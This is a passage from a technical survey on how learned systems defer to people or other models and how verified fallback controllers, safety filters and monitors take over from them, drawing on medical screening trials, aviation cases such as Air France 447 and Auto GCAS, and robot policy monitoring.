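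Agents, models that carry out tasks by using tools over many steps, could recover from mistakes by checking and revising their work. But a model that favours its own output may approve a poor result, so its approval would be weak evidence that the work is good. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check is less exposed to this problem because it compares two answers without judging the quality of either. It works for a short answer such as a birthday, but two research reports can differ in many ways and both be sound, or agree and share the same mistake.

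## Handing hard cases to a person or another model

When a system abstains, somebody else usually has to decide. Deferral passes the case to a particular person or model, so the right choice depends on the recipient as well as on the model's confidence. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a model that detects melanoma but is often wrong about tumours without pigment. A system that abstained at low confidence would send all these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising such tumours, patients do better with the model's uncertain answer.

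Madras and colleagues call their approach learning to defer. It minimises the loss of the whole system:

L = Σ [(1 − s_i) × ℓ(y_i, model's answer) + s_i × ℓ(y_i, recipient's answer)]

Here s_i is 1 if the system defers case i and 0 if the model answers it, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. If the recipient's loss is the same on every case, this becomes ordinary abstention with a fixed penalty for each abstention, so Chow's rule is a special case.

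Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when all errors cost the same. The system should defer when

P(expert is right | x) ≥ max_y P(y | x)

The right-hand side is the model's confidence, if the model is calibrated. If the expert's time costs c, the expert's advantage must be at least c.

Suppose a model is 70% confident about two kinds of chest X-ray, and this confidence is accurate. A radiologist is right 90% of the time on the first kind and 60% on the second. With 100 X-rays of each kind, the expected errors are:

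| Policy | First kind | Second kind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers everything | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| The radiologist answers everything | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| The system defers only the first kind | 10 | 30 | 40 |

No confidence threshold could produce the last row, because the model is equally confident on both kinds of case. If consulting the radiologist counted as a quarter of an error, the system should handle both kinds itself, since deferring the first kind prevents only a fifth of an error per case.

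### Training a model to defer

Learning this rule requires the expert's answers on a set of training cases. One approach trains a classifier and a separate model that predicts whether the expert will be right, then compares their outputs. Mozannar and Sontag instead treat deferral as an extra class in a single network. The loss on each example is −log p_y, where y is the correct class, plus −log p_defer if the expert was right.

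With enough data and a flexible enough network, the output for each class approaches its true probability divided by 1 + e, and the output for deferral approaches e / (1 + e), where e is the expert's chance of being right. For the first kind of X-ray, the top class gets 0.7/1.9, or 37%, and deferral gets 0.9/1.9, or 47%, so the system defers. For the second kind, the figures are 44% and 38%, so the system classifies the X-ray itself.

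Joint training also lets the model specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population of two groups, in which the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple classifier trained alone on both groups fits neither, while one trained jointly with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the expert and concentrate on the smaller. But a specialised classifier is a poor substitute when the expert is away, so a hospital that also wants cover at night might prefer the less specialised one.

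### Cascades of models

In a cascade, a small model answers when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes the input to a larger model. This saves computation if most inputs are easy.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes three situations in which the small model's confidence is a poor basis for deciding whether to defer an input to a second model. The second model may be a specialist that does worse on some of the inputs it receives. The labels may be so noisy that the small model has low confidence but the large one can't do better. The data may also have shifted. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) therefore also predicts how confident the large model would be, without running it. Together with a better confidence score for the small model, this reduced the number of deferred inputs by up to 42.5%.

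Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested a cascade of two image classifiers with a fixed confidence threshold of 0.7. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the cascade was right 92% of the time, compared with 75% for the small model and 94% for the large one. It used about 60% of the large model's energy. When they added noise, blur and other corruptions to the images, they found three kinds of failure.

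On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the large model was still useful, with 84% accuracy at the mildest noise level, but the small model no longer deferred the right inputs. The cascade's routing score, where 0 is random and 1 is ideal, fell from 0.69 to about 0.35 under noise, and poor routing reduced accuracy by about 19 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, severe noise reduced both models' accuracy to about 10% or less, so better routing would not have helped.

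The third failure appeared in sequences of 30 frames with gradually changing images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 80–85%, so the small model should have deferred more images, but the share it deferred fell from 51% to 34–39%. The cascade's answers also changed less from frame to frame, so an operator who monitored only their stability would have seen an apparent improvement.

### Handing over partway through

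A model may need help with only one part of a long answer. In *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, Rayan and Tewari (2025) tested two ways to defer part of an answer to an expert. In a one-time handover, the model writes the beginning and the expert writes the rest. In token-level deferral, the expert supplies single tokens (words or parts of words) and the model continues from them, so the expert can correct an early mistake before later text builds on it.

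In a test of one-time handover on route planning, a neural network ordered 50 cities and could pass a partial route to a slower conventional solver to complete. Compared with random deferral, one-time handover reduced the area under the curve of loss against the number of deferred steps by 11.5%. The best method that deferred only whole routes reduced it by 6.2%.

For news summaries, where the expert was a larger language model, token-level deferral reduced the area by 7.6%, about half of the 15.5% reduction that perfect choices would achieve. One-time handover reduced it by 2.4% and whole-summary deferral by at most 0.4%, but the results varied too much between runs to tell whether these two methods differ. The benefit of partial deferral therefore depends on whether the expert can help in small steps.

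The one-time method sets the handover point from the input, before the model has produced any output, so the recipient could know in advance when to take over. But unlike Goel and colleagues' stopping policy, it can't react to unexpected problems.

### Trials in breast screening

Breast screening offers some of the best clinical evidence on dividing cases between a model and people. In many countries two radiologists read every mammogram, although most show no cancer. Three recent studies used an AI system to decide which mammograms needed less human reading.

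- In Sweden, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or AI-supported reading. The AI system sent each mammogram to one radiologist or two and helped them to find suspicious areas.
- In Spain, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. In the AI strategy, no radiologist read the mammograms that the system classed as low-risk, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.
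- In the Netherlands, researchers simulated a strategy on 41,469 past examinations, as described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The AI system decided alone when its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the other cases.

The table compares each strategy with standard double reading. The Swedish figures are from AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

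| Study | Radiologists' reading workload | Cancers detected | False alarms or recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, randomised | −44% | +29% | No increase in false positives |
| Spain, paired | −64% | +15% | Recalls +15% |
| Netherlands, simulated | −38% | About the same | Recalls about the same |

The Swedish trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. This is a good test of whether using fewer readers causes more cancers to be missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit set in advance.

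In the Swedish and Spanish trials, radiologists received AI support as well as fewer cases, so the results don't show how much of the extra detection came from the routing. The Dutch simulation isolates the routing better. The AI system separated cancers from normal cases much better when it was certain (area under the curve 0.96, where 0.5 is chance) than when it was uncertain (0.87). But the simulation can't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the uncertain cases.

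The three strategies are closer to a cascade than to learning to defer, since none of them predicts how well a radiologist would do on each mammogram. They work partly because two radiologists are a strong fallback on nearly every case.

A person can also defer to the model. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* analyses past mammograms and includes one scenario in which the AI system decides whenever the radiologist is uncertain, and another that combines their decisions in those cases. Combining them raised the area under the curve from 0.83 for unaided radiologists to 0.88.

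### When the model or the expert changes

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report that a threshold based on 2016 data failed when they ran an AI system at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect care. In 2023, the system flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service, where the first human readers flagged 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where they flagged 5.3%.

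The system still ranked cases as well as before, with an area under the curve of 0.98, but the old threshold was now too sensitive. The researchers changed it after about two weeks, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. There had been a sign of this problem in the earlier data, where the system flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine, compared with 6.3% on an older one from the same manufacturer.

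Missed cancers take longer to show up than excess recalls, which are visible within weeks. The two services found only 73 cancers among 9,266 women, and the figures varied a lot from week to week. A threshold that had become too lenient would therefore have been much harder to detect than one that had become too strict.

An expert's accuracy can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. A system trained on a radiologist's average accuracy would defer too often at some hours and too rarely at others.

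Mou and colleagues trained a network to track an expert's accuracy over time, based partly on whether the expert's recent answers were right. In a simulation of chest X-ray reading over a working week, the network raised the system's area under the curve from 0.79 to 0.84, although the researchers had exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to compare. When they replayed real answers from three people who had labelled photographs, accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

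Most of the improvement came from learning the expert's usual pattern. Removing feedback about recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points, though feedback mattered more when the expert departed from that pattern. The system receives the expert's answers only on deferred cases, so if it stops deferring to a tired expert, it has no way to detect when the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check whether the expert has recovered.

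If a shift makes the system overestimate the model's and the expert's accuracy by the same amount, the routing doesn't change, because the rule depends only on the difference between them. Unequal errors can send a case to the wrong one. Suppose the system estimates that the model is 90% accurate and the expert 85%, so it keeps the case. If unfamiliar images have reduced the model's accuracy to 60% and the expert's to 80%, it should have deferred to the expert. Mitra and colleagues changed only the images, and Mou and colleagues only the expert, so neither experiment shows what happens when both estimates are out of date.

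### Limited time, over-reliance and lost skill

If a team can review only 200 cases a day, the system should send the 200 on which people are expected to outperform the model by the most, which may not be those on which the model is least confident. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe a version of learning to defer that limits the share of cases sent to the expert. But a distribution shift can make many cases difficult at once, when the reviewers are already busy. Robots that ask for help and driverless cars with remote staff face the same problem.

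Deferral can also move work to scarcer staff. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader of each mammogram with the AI system. Initial human reads fell by 46%, but reads to settle disagreements rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time still fell by 32%. However, some screening services let radiographers do initial reads but not settle disagreements, so the time saved may not reduce the load on their most senior readers.

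People may also accept a model's answer when they should correct it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists categorized 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists categorized 80% and 20% correctly. Measuring radiologists' accuracy without suggestions would therefore overestimate how well they catch the model's mistakes.

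People's skills can fade when a model does much of their work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI assistance. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain some of the drop.

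In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft, Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which are often the hardest. The operator must also monitor the system, although people are poor at watching for rare events. When the system fails, the operator needs practised skills and a current understanding of the process, but has had little chance to maintain either. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may require the most operator training, because their operators rarely need to intervene.

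### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, found in its 2012 final report that ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was on a rest break, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

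The aircraft also switched to a control mode without its usual protection against stalling, in which the wings lose lift. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The faulty readings lasted less than a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

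In one sense, the autopilot abstained correctly. It disconnected when it could not rely on its speed readings, and an alarm alerted the crew. But it left surprised pilots to fly a less protected aircraft at night. The BEA found that the co-pilots had received no high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. A designer who relied on data from ordinary flights would have greatly overestimated their chance of success.

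The signals after the handover were also confusing. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again. A good alarm therefore has to remain meaningful after the handover, even in conditions far outside normal operation.

### What makes a handover work

Drivers have the shortest time to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) analysed 129 studies and found an average response time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded more slowly when holding a phone or looking at another task. They responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone, and faster when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment.

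Drivers can respond quickly but still take time to regain good control. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A system that gives ten seconds' warning could therefore hand over too late, even if nearly every driver responds promptly.

Bainbridge recommended that operators regularly control the process by hand, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. The BEA also recommended training in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude. Bainbridge warned against making machines degrade gracefully in the way people do, because a gradual decline can hide a failure from the person monitoring it. An automatic controller may compensate for a growing fault until it reaches its limit, then hand over a process that is already nearly out of control. Bainbridge therefore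 recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. A system that declines gradually can avoid this problem only if it signals the decline early.

When there is more time, the recipient can form an opinion before seeing the model's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when the software made them decide first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. Participants tended to like these designs least, so choosing a design by user ratings might encourage over-reliance.

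The recipient also needs the right information. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) studied nine hospitals that trained junior doctors to hand over patients in a fixed format. The format covered how ill the patient was, what remained to be done and what might go wrong, and the receiving doctor repeated the main points. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, and handovers took no longer. These were planned handovers between people, so the figures may not apply to an alarm from a machine. But a model that defers a scan could usefully supply similar information, such as its leading diagnoses and the reason for its uncertainty, as long as the reader does not simply adopt the first diagnosis.

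## Fallback controllers that take over from a learned controller

A fallback controller is a simpler, trusted controller that can replace a learned one within a fraction of a second. This speed matters because a person often can't take over in time. Drivers need 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a takeover request, and a car at 20 m/s travels 54 metres in that time. Engineers can prove or thoroughly test how a fallback controller behaves, which is rarely possible for a large neural network.

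### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha described the standard design, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. The system can still run the fast program, as long as that program can only rearrange items, not add, delete or change them. A simple check then goes through the list once to confirm it is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead.

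Control commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to determine whether a steering command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check where the command would lead. The system carries out a command if the simple controller could still stabilise the machine afterwards, and otherwise rejects it. The architecture therefore has three parts:

- a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network and needs no proof of safety
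- a simple, verified fallback controller
- a decision module that checks each command and switches between the two controllers

Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the older control laws can keep it stable.

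The fallback must also be protected from the software it replaces. Sha requires that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time. A neural network that used up all of a shared processor's time could disable the fallback without ever issuing a bad command.

### When the switch must act

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety limit. A state is recoverable if the fallback controller, starting from there, can keep the system within those limits from then on. If φ(t; x) is the state that the system reaches after the fallback has been in control for t seconds, starting from state x, the recoverable set is

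R = {x : φ(t; x) is admissible for every t ≥ 0}

Many admissible states are not recoverable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The state is admissible because the car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

The decision module must therefore switch to the fallback before the system breaks a safety limit. At each step, it predicts the state that the learned controller's command would produce. It lets the command through if that state is in R and otherwise uses the fallback, which is certain to keep the system safe because the current state is still in R. The system never leaves R, whatever the learned controller outputs.

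For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the fallback might simply be full braking. If the speed is v, the braking deceleration is a and the brakes take τ seconds to respond, the car needs a distance of

d = vτ + v² / (2a)

At 20 m/s, with 5 m/s² of braking and a half-second delay, the car travels 10 metres before it starts to slow and another 40 while braking, so the fallback must start at least 50 metres from the obstacle. At 30 m/s it would need 105 metres.

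This calculation assumes a steady speed during the delay. If the learned controller is accelerating at 2 m/s² when the fallback takes over, and the car keeps accelerating until the brakes respond, it needs just over 54 metres to stop. The switching distance also depends on the time between checks. A module that checks ten times a second could find the car 52 metres away at one check and 50 at the next, so it should switch at 52. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common technique for this, which is to shrink the recoverable set by the most that the state can change in one time step.

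### Computing the recoverable states

The braking formula works because a car on a straight road has only two relevant variables, distance and speed. For more complicated machines, engineers can use reachability analysis to compute all the states from which some controller could keep the system safe. One method divides the state space into a grid and works backwards from the unsafe states. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six.

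An alternative is to simulate the fallback while the machine is running. Hobbs and colleagues describe a decision module that predicts the next state under the proposed command, then simulates the fallback from that state for a fixed time. It accepts the command if the simulated path breaks no limits and ends in a backup set, a small set of states in which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a car or a drone, the backup set might consist of safe places to stay still, and for an aeroplane, which can't stop in the air, it might be a circling path in a safe area.

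Simulation handles changing surroundings more easily, since the module only has to update the simulated obstacles instead of recomputing the whole set. However, prediction errors tend to grow with the length of the simulated path.

Simulation can replace the proof that the fallback is safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), the fallback proposes a plan and a module checks it by simulation. The fallback can itself be a neural network, because the system can follow the last plan that passed if a new one fails. Mehmood and colleagues used neural networks to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, although the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

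### Filters that change an action as little as possible

A Simplex switch replaces the learned controller's command completely, even when a small correction would be enough. A safety filter instead finds the safe command closest to the learned controller's.

A common version uses a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. Suppose the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. If the learned controller proposes u_des, the filter solves

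minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + αh(x) ≥ 0

The constraint limits how fast the safety margin h may shrink, and this limit falls to zero as the system approaches the boundary. The constant α sets how early the filter intervenes.

For the car, ignoring the delay, h = d − v²/10 is the distance left over after full braking. The constraint then becomes an upper limit on acceleration:

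u ≤ 5 × (αh/v − 1)

The table shows this limit, in m/s², for a car at 20 m/s.

| Distance to obstacle | Limit with α = 0.5 | Limit with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 0 | 15 |
| 60 m | −2.5 | 5 |
| 50 m | −3.75 | 0 |
| 40 m | −5 | −5 |

With α = 0.5, the filter stops the car from accelerating at 80 metres and requires half braking at 60. With α = 2, it intervenes much later but more abruptly. If the learned controller is already braking hard enough, the filter does not change its command.

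The limit is never below −5, so the brakes can always satisfy it. A designer has to choose h carefully to ensure this. Using distance alone as h would not work, because acceleration immediately affects only speed. The main difficulty is finding a large safe set with a suitable h, much as it is for Simplex.

In simulations by Hobbs and colleagues, filters intervened more smoothly than switches but were slightly more conservative. Filters also need more computation because they solve a small optimisation problem at every step.

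### Keeping a plan that works without the camera

Filters and switches normally assume that the system knows its own state to within a known error. A robot that estimates its position with a neural network may lose track of its position when it encounters unfamiliar images. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) address this case in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. They assume that some simpler measurements, such as a drone's speed and orientation, stay accurate when vision fails.

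They define a recovery set, X_R, as a set of states in which the robot can stay safe using only these measurements. For example, a drone that has landed in a field is in such a set because it can avoid hitting obstacles without seeing them.

Their method builds on model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, takes the first action and then plans again. At each step the controller computes two plans. The nominal plan pursues the task with the help of the camera, while the fallback plan leads to the recovery set without it. If R_k is the set of all states that the robot could be in after k steps of the fallback plan, the controller solves

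minimise the cost of the nominal plan, subject to:

- R_k lies within the safety limits for k = 0, …, T
- R_(T+1) lies within X_R
- both plans begin with the same action

R_k allows for wind and other disturbances, and for position errors up to a chosen bound. Because the first action is shared, the robot has already completed the first step of the fallback plan once the controller takes that action. If a monitor then reports that vision has failed, the robot can continue with the rest of the plan without using the new position estimate, which may be wrong.

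Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that had to cross a busy road with safe landing areas on both sides. Their controller kept a landing on the near side possible at first, then slowed down and crossed only once it had found a plan for landing on the far side. A drone that looked for a fallback plan only after its vision failed had to crash-land on the road.

The guarantee also requires the monitor to raise the alarm in time. Sinha and colleagues calibrate it on recorded runs, using the score of an anomaly detector at the moment when the position error first exceeds the bound. If m of these runs contain such a fault, the probability that a new run stays within the safety limits is at least

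1 − δ − 1/(m + 1) − TV

where the designer chooses δ, and TV is the total variation distance between the faults in the recorded runs and those in use. With 49 recorded faults, δ = 8% and no shift between the two, the probability is at least 90%. A poor anomaly detector does not invalidate this bound but causes more false alarms.

One test of the full system used a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. The aircraft's vision network had been trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and the tests added rain, snow and darkness. The system was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900 more. With the permitted risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs in which the fallback stopped the aircraft, it would otherwise have left the runway, and the other stops were unnecessary.

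The calibration runs and the tests used the same mix of weather, so the experiment doesn't show how the monitor would handle a kind of failure nobody had recorded. For such a failure, TV could be large enough to make the guarantee worthless. Monitoring is even harder for learned robot policies, which both interpret images and choose actions.

### Handing control back

The decision module in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) returns control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable. If the module hands control back when the car is barely inside the recoverable set, the learned controller may accelerate and trigger the fallback again a moment later. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such rapid switching can wear out machinery and be unpleasant for passengers.

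One remedy is to use different thresholds for switching to the fallback and switching back. For example, the fallback could take over when the car has only its stopping distance left, and hand back control only when the car has at least 20 metres more than that. Hobbs and colleagues also describe latched systems, in which the fallback stays in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person's approval.

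A large margin doesn't help if a failed perception system caused the alarm, because the learned controller would still be receiving wrong information. Sinha and colleagues' method never returns control to the learned controller after an alarm. Their guarantee covers only the first fault in a run, and they leave a safe return to future work.

Engineers can also use a fallback, often called a shield in this setting, while a controller is learning by trial and error. The shield prevents accidents, but a controller that it always rescues may not learn to avoid danger by itself. Hobbs and colleagues describe how best to include a shield in training as an open research question.

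### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has used this approach on American F-16 fighters since 2014, with the human pilot as the untrusted controller. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, and compares this path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the two intersect, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

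Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft repeatedly ordered the student to recover, without effect. Auto GCAS then pulled the student's aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system, Auto GCAS, with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The paper attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent almost three quarters of all F-16 fatalities. The newer F-35 has also had Auto GCAS since 2019.

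The designers ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which gives less protection.

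The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is strong evidence that a simple fallback can rescue an aircraft from a controller that nobody can verify, in this case a human pilot. It is weaker evidence about learned controllers, because trained pilots seldom fly towards the ground by mistake, while a neural network outside its competence might trigger the fallback constantly. Auto GCAS also relies on a terrain map and conventional navigation, so it avoids the risk of a vision network failing at the same time as the controller.

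### The aviation standard

Aviation engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. The current standard is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards organisation ASTM International. It replaced *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), which covered only unmanned aircraft. The new version still focuses mainly on unmanned aircraft but may also apply to parts of crewed ones.

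The standard describes a complex function that developers have not assured in the usual way, surrounded by an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. These parts must be as reliable as the aircraft's safety assessment requires. Developers can then update the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval, which would suit a neural network that they retrain often. The appendices include worked examples of ground-collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot.

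The standard helps developers gather evidence for a regulator but does not itself permit an aircraft to fly. That evidence may have to be very strong, because commercial aviation sets safety requirements for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, according to Hobbs and colleagues. To stay below that rate, if a vision network failed in one flight hour in a thousand, its monitor could miss only one fault in a million. Calibrating a monitor to that level with Sinha and colleagues' method would take about a million recorded faults, so conventional sensors or physical limits would probably have to provide most of the assurance.

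### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers a stated safety condition, not completion of the task. A delivery drone that always lands before reaching its destination can satisfy "never hit anything" without delivering any parcels. The condition can also be incomplete. Auto GCAS prevents collisions with the ground, but avoiding other aircraft requires a separate system. When several such systems are triggered at once, one design handles the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft might enter a forbidden zone to avoid hitting the ground.

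The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the machine. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 2.5 m/s² instead of 5. A car that starts its fallback 50 metres from the obstacle will hit it at about 14 m/s, even though the switch and the fallback both worked as designed.

Errors in the state estimate have a similar effect. If a vision network overestimates the distance by 10 metres, the fallback starts when the obstacle is only 40 metres away, and the car hits it at 10 m/s. Adding 10 metres to the threshold is enough only if the error never exceeds 10 metres. The engineering tests by Lawal and colleagues showed how often error estimates fail on inputs outside the training range. The fallback may therefore be least reliable in the conditions that make the learned controller fail.

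Larger margins reduce performance. A designer who always assumed wet roads would start the fallback at 90 metres instead of 50, so on dry roads the learned controller could never use the 40 metres in between. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that quick-to-compute switching rules can be overly conservative when the safe set they are based on is too small.

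Having more than one fallback can recover some of this performance. If a car can also avoid the obstacle by steering onto an empty hard shoulder, and needs only 35 metres to do so, the learned controller can stay in charge until the car is that close. But the system must confirm that the shoulder is empty, which probably requires vision. An experimental system for avoiding mid-air collisions considers nine manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues describe a popular rule for such systems, which is to wait until only one manoeuvre still works and then use it.

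A fallback also adds parts that can fail and that engineers must test. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one if a simple controller could do the whole job.

### Softening the switch

A Simplex switch transfers control suddenly, even if conditions have worsened gradually. Blending the two controllers' commands as the system approaches the boundary can soften the transition, but a blend of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the learned controller steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, averaging their commands steers the system straight into it. A safety filter avoids this problem because it checks the command it actually sends.

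A system can also have several fallback stages. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which handle an emergency and then hand back control, from reversionary controllers, which complete the rest of the task at lower performance. A drone could first switch to a slower, verified route-following controller and land only if that controller also became unsafe. As in Herlihy and Wing's ordered specifications, the designer decides in advance what the system should still do at each stage.

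Fallbacks can also operate at different levels of one machine. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design for unmanned aircraft in which separate monitors check the mission plan, the route, the guidance commands and the aircraft's basic stability. If the planner produces an unsafe route, the system can replace it without taking over the steering.

The braking formula can turn the step into something closer to a slope. Suppose the car can estimate how far ahead its vision is reliable, and limits its speed so that it can always stop within that distance. With the same brakes and delay as before, the limits are:

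| Reliable vision | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 50 m | 20 m/s |
| 30 m | 15 m/s |
| 15 m | 10 m/s |
| 5 m | 5 m/s |

As fog thickens, the car slows down steadily and may never need an emergency stop. However, driving this slowly, or stopping, may endanger the traffic behind it. The speed limits also depend on the car's estimate of how far it can see reliably. If it estimates 50 metres when the true distance is 30, it will drive at 20 m/s, detect a stationary obstacle only 30 metres away, and hit it at about 14 m/s.

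## Detecting failure and recovering in learned robot policies

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the carrot in the bowl" into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it to imitate human demonstrations. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports that VLAs remain highly sensitive to changes in lighting, the shape and position of objects, and the wording of the instruction.

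A VLA rarely has a verified fallback controller like those that brake a car or land a drone. To build one for a robot arm stacking dishes, engineers would need to know where every dish is and how it will move when touched. The arm can usually stop, but it would still have to recover a dropped plate. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) points out that restoring a displaced object is itself a manipulation problem. A fallback would therefore need much of the skill of the policy it replaces.

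A policy can also cause its own distribution shift. Demonstrations mostly show people succeeding, so a robot that drops something may face a scene its training data barely covers. Giving the robot more time seldom helps. When Landeg and Tambe doubled the time limit for three VLAs on long simulated tasks, success rates rose by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points.

### Erratic movement and lack of progress

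Agia divides failures into two types. In an erratic failure, the policy's plan keeps changing, so the robot may jitter or hit something. In a task progression failure, the robot moves smoothly but gets no closer to its goal; it may stall, for example, or put an object in the wrong place. An erratic robot can do damage within seconds, while a stalled one usually doesn't need to be caught as quickly. Agia's monitoring system, Sentinel, therefore has a fast monitor for the first type and a slow one for the second.

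The fast monitor checks whether successive plans agree. Suppose a policy plans 16 moves, carries out the first 8 and then plans another 16. Moves 9 to 16 appear in both plans. Comparing one plan directly with the next would cause false alarms, because a policy may have two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, and choose between them at random. Sentinel compares whole distributions of plans instead:

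1. Each time the policy plans, it generates a batch of possible plans.
2. The monitor measures the statistical distance between the old batch and the new one, over the moves they share.
3. It adds up these distances over the run.
4. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold that 95% of earlier successful runs stayed below.

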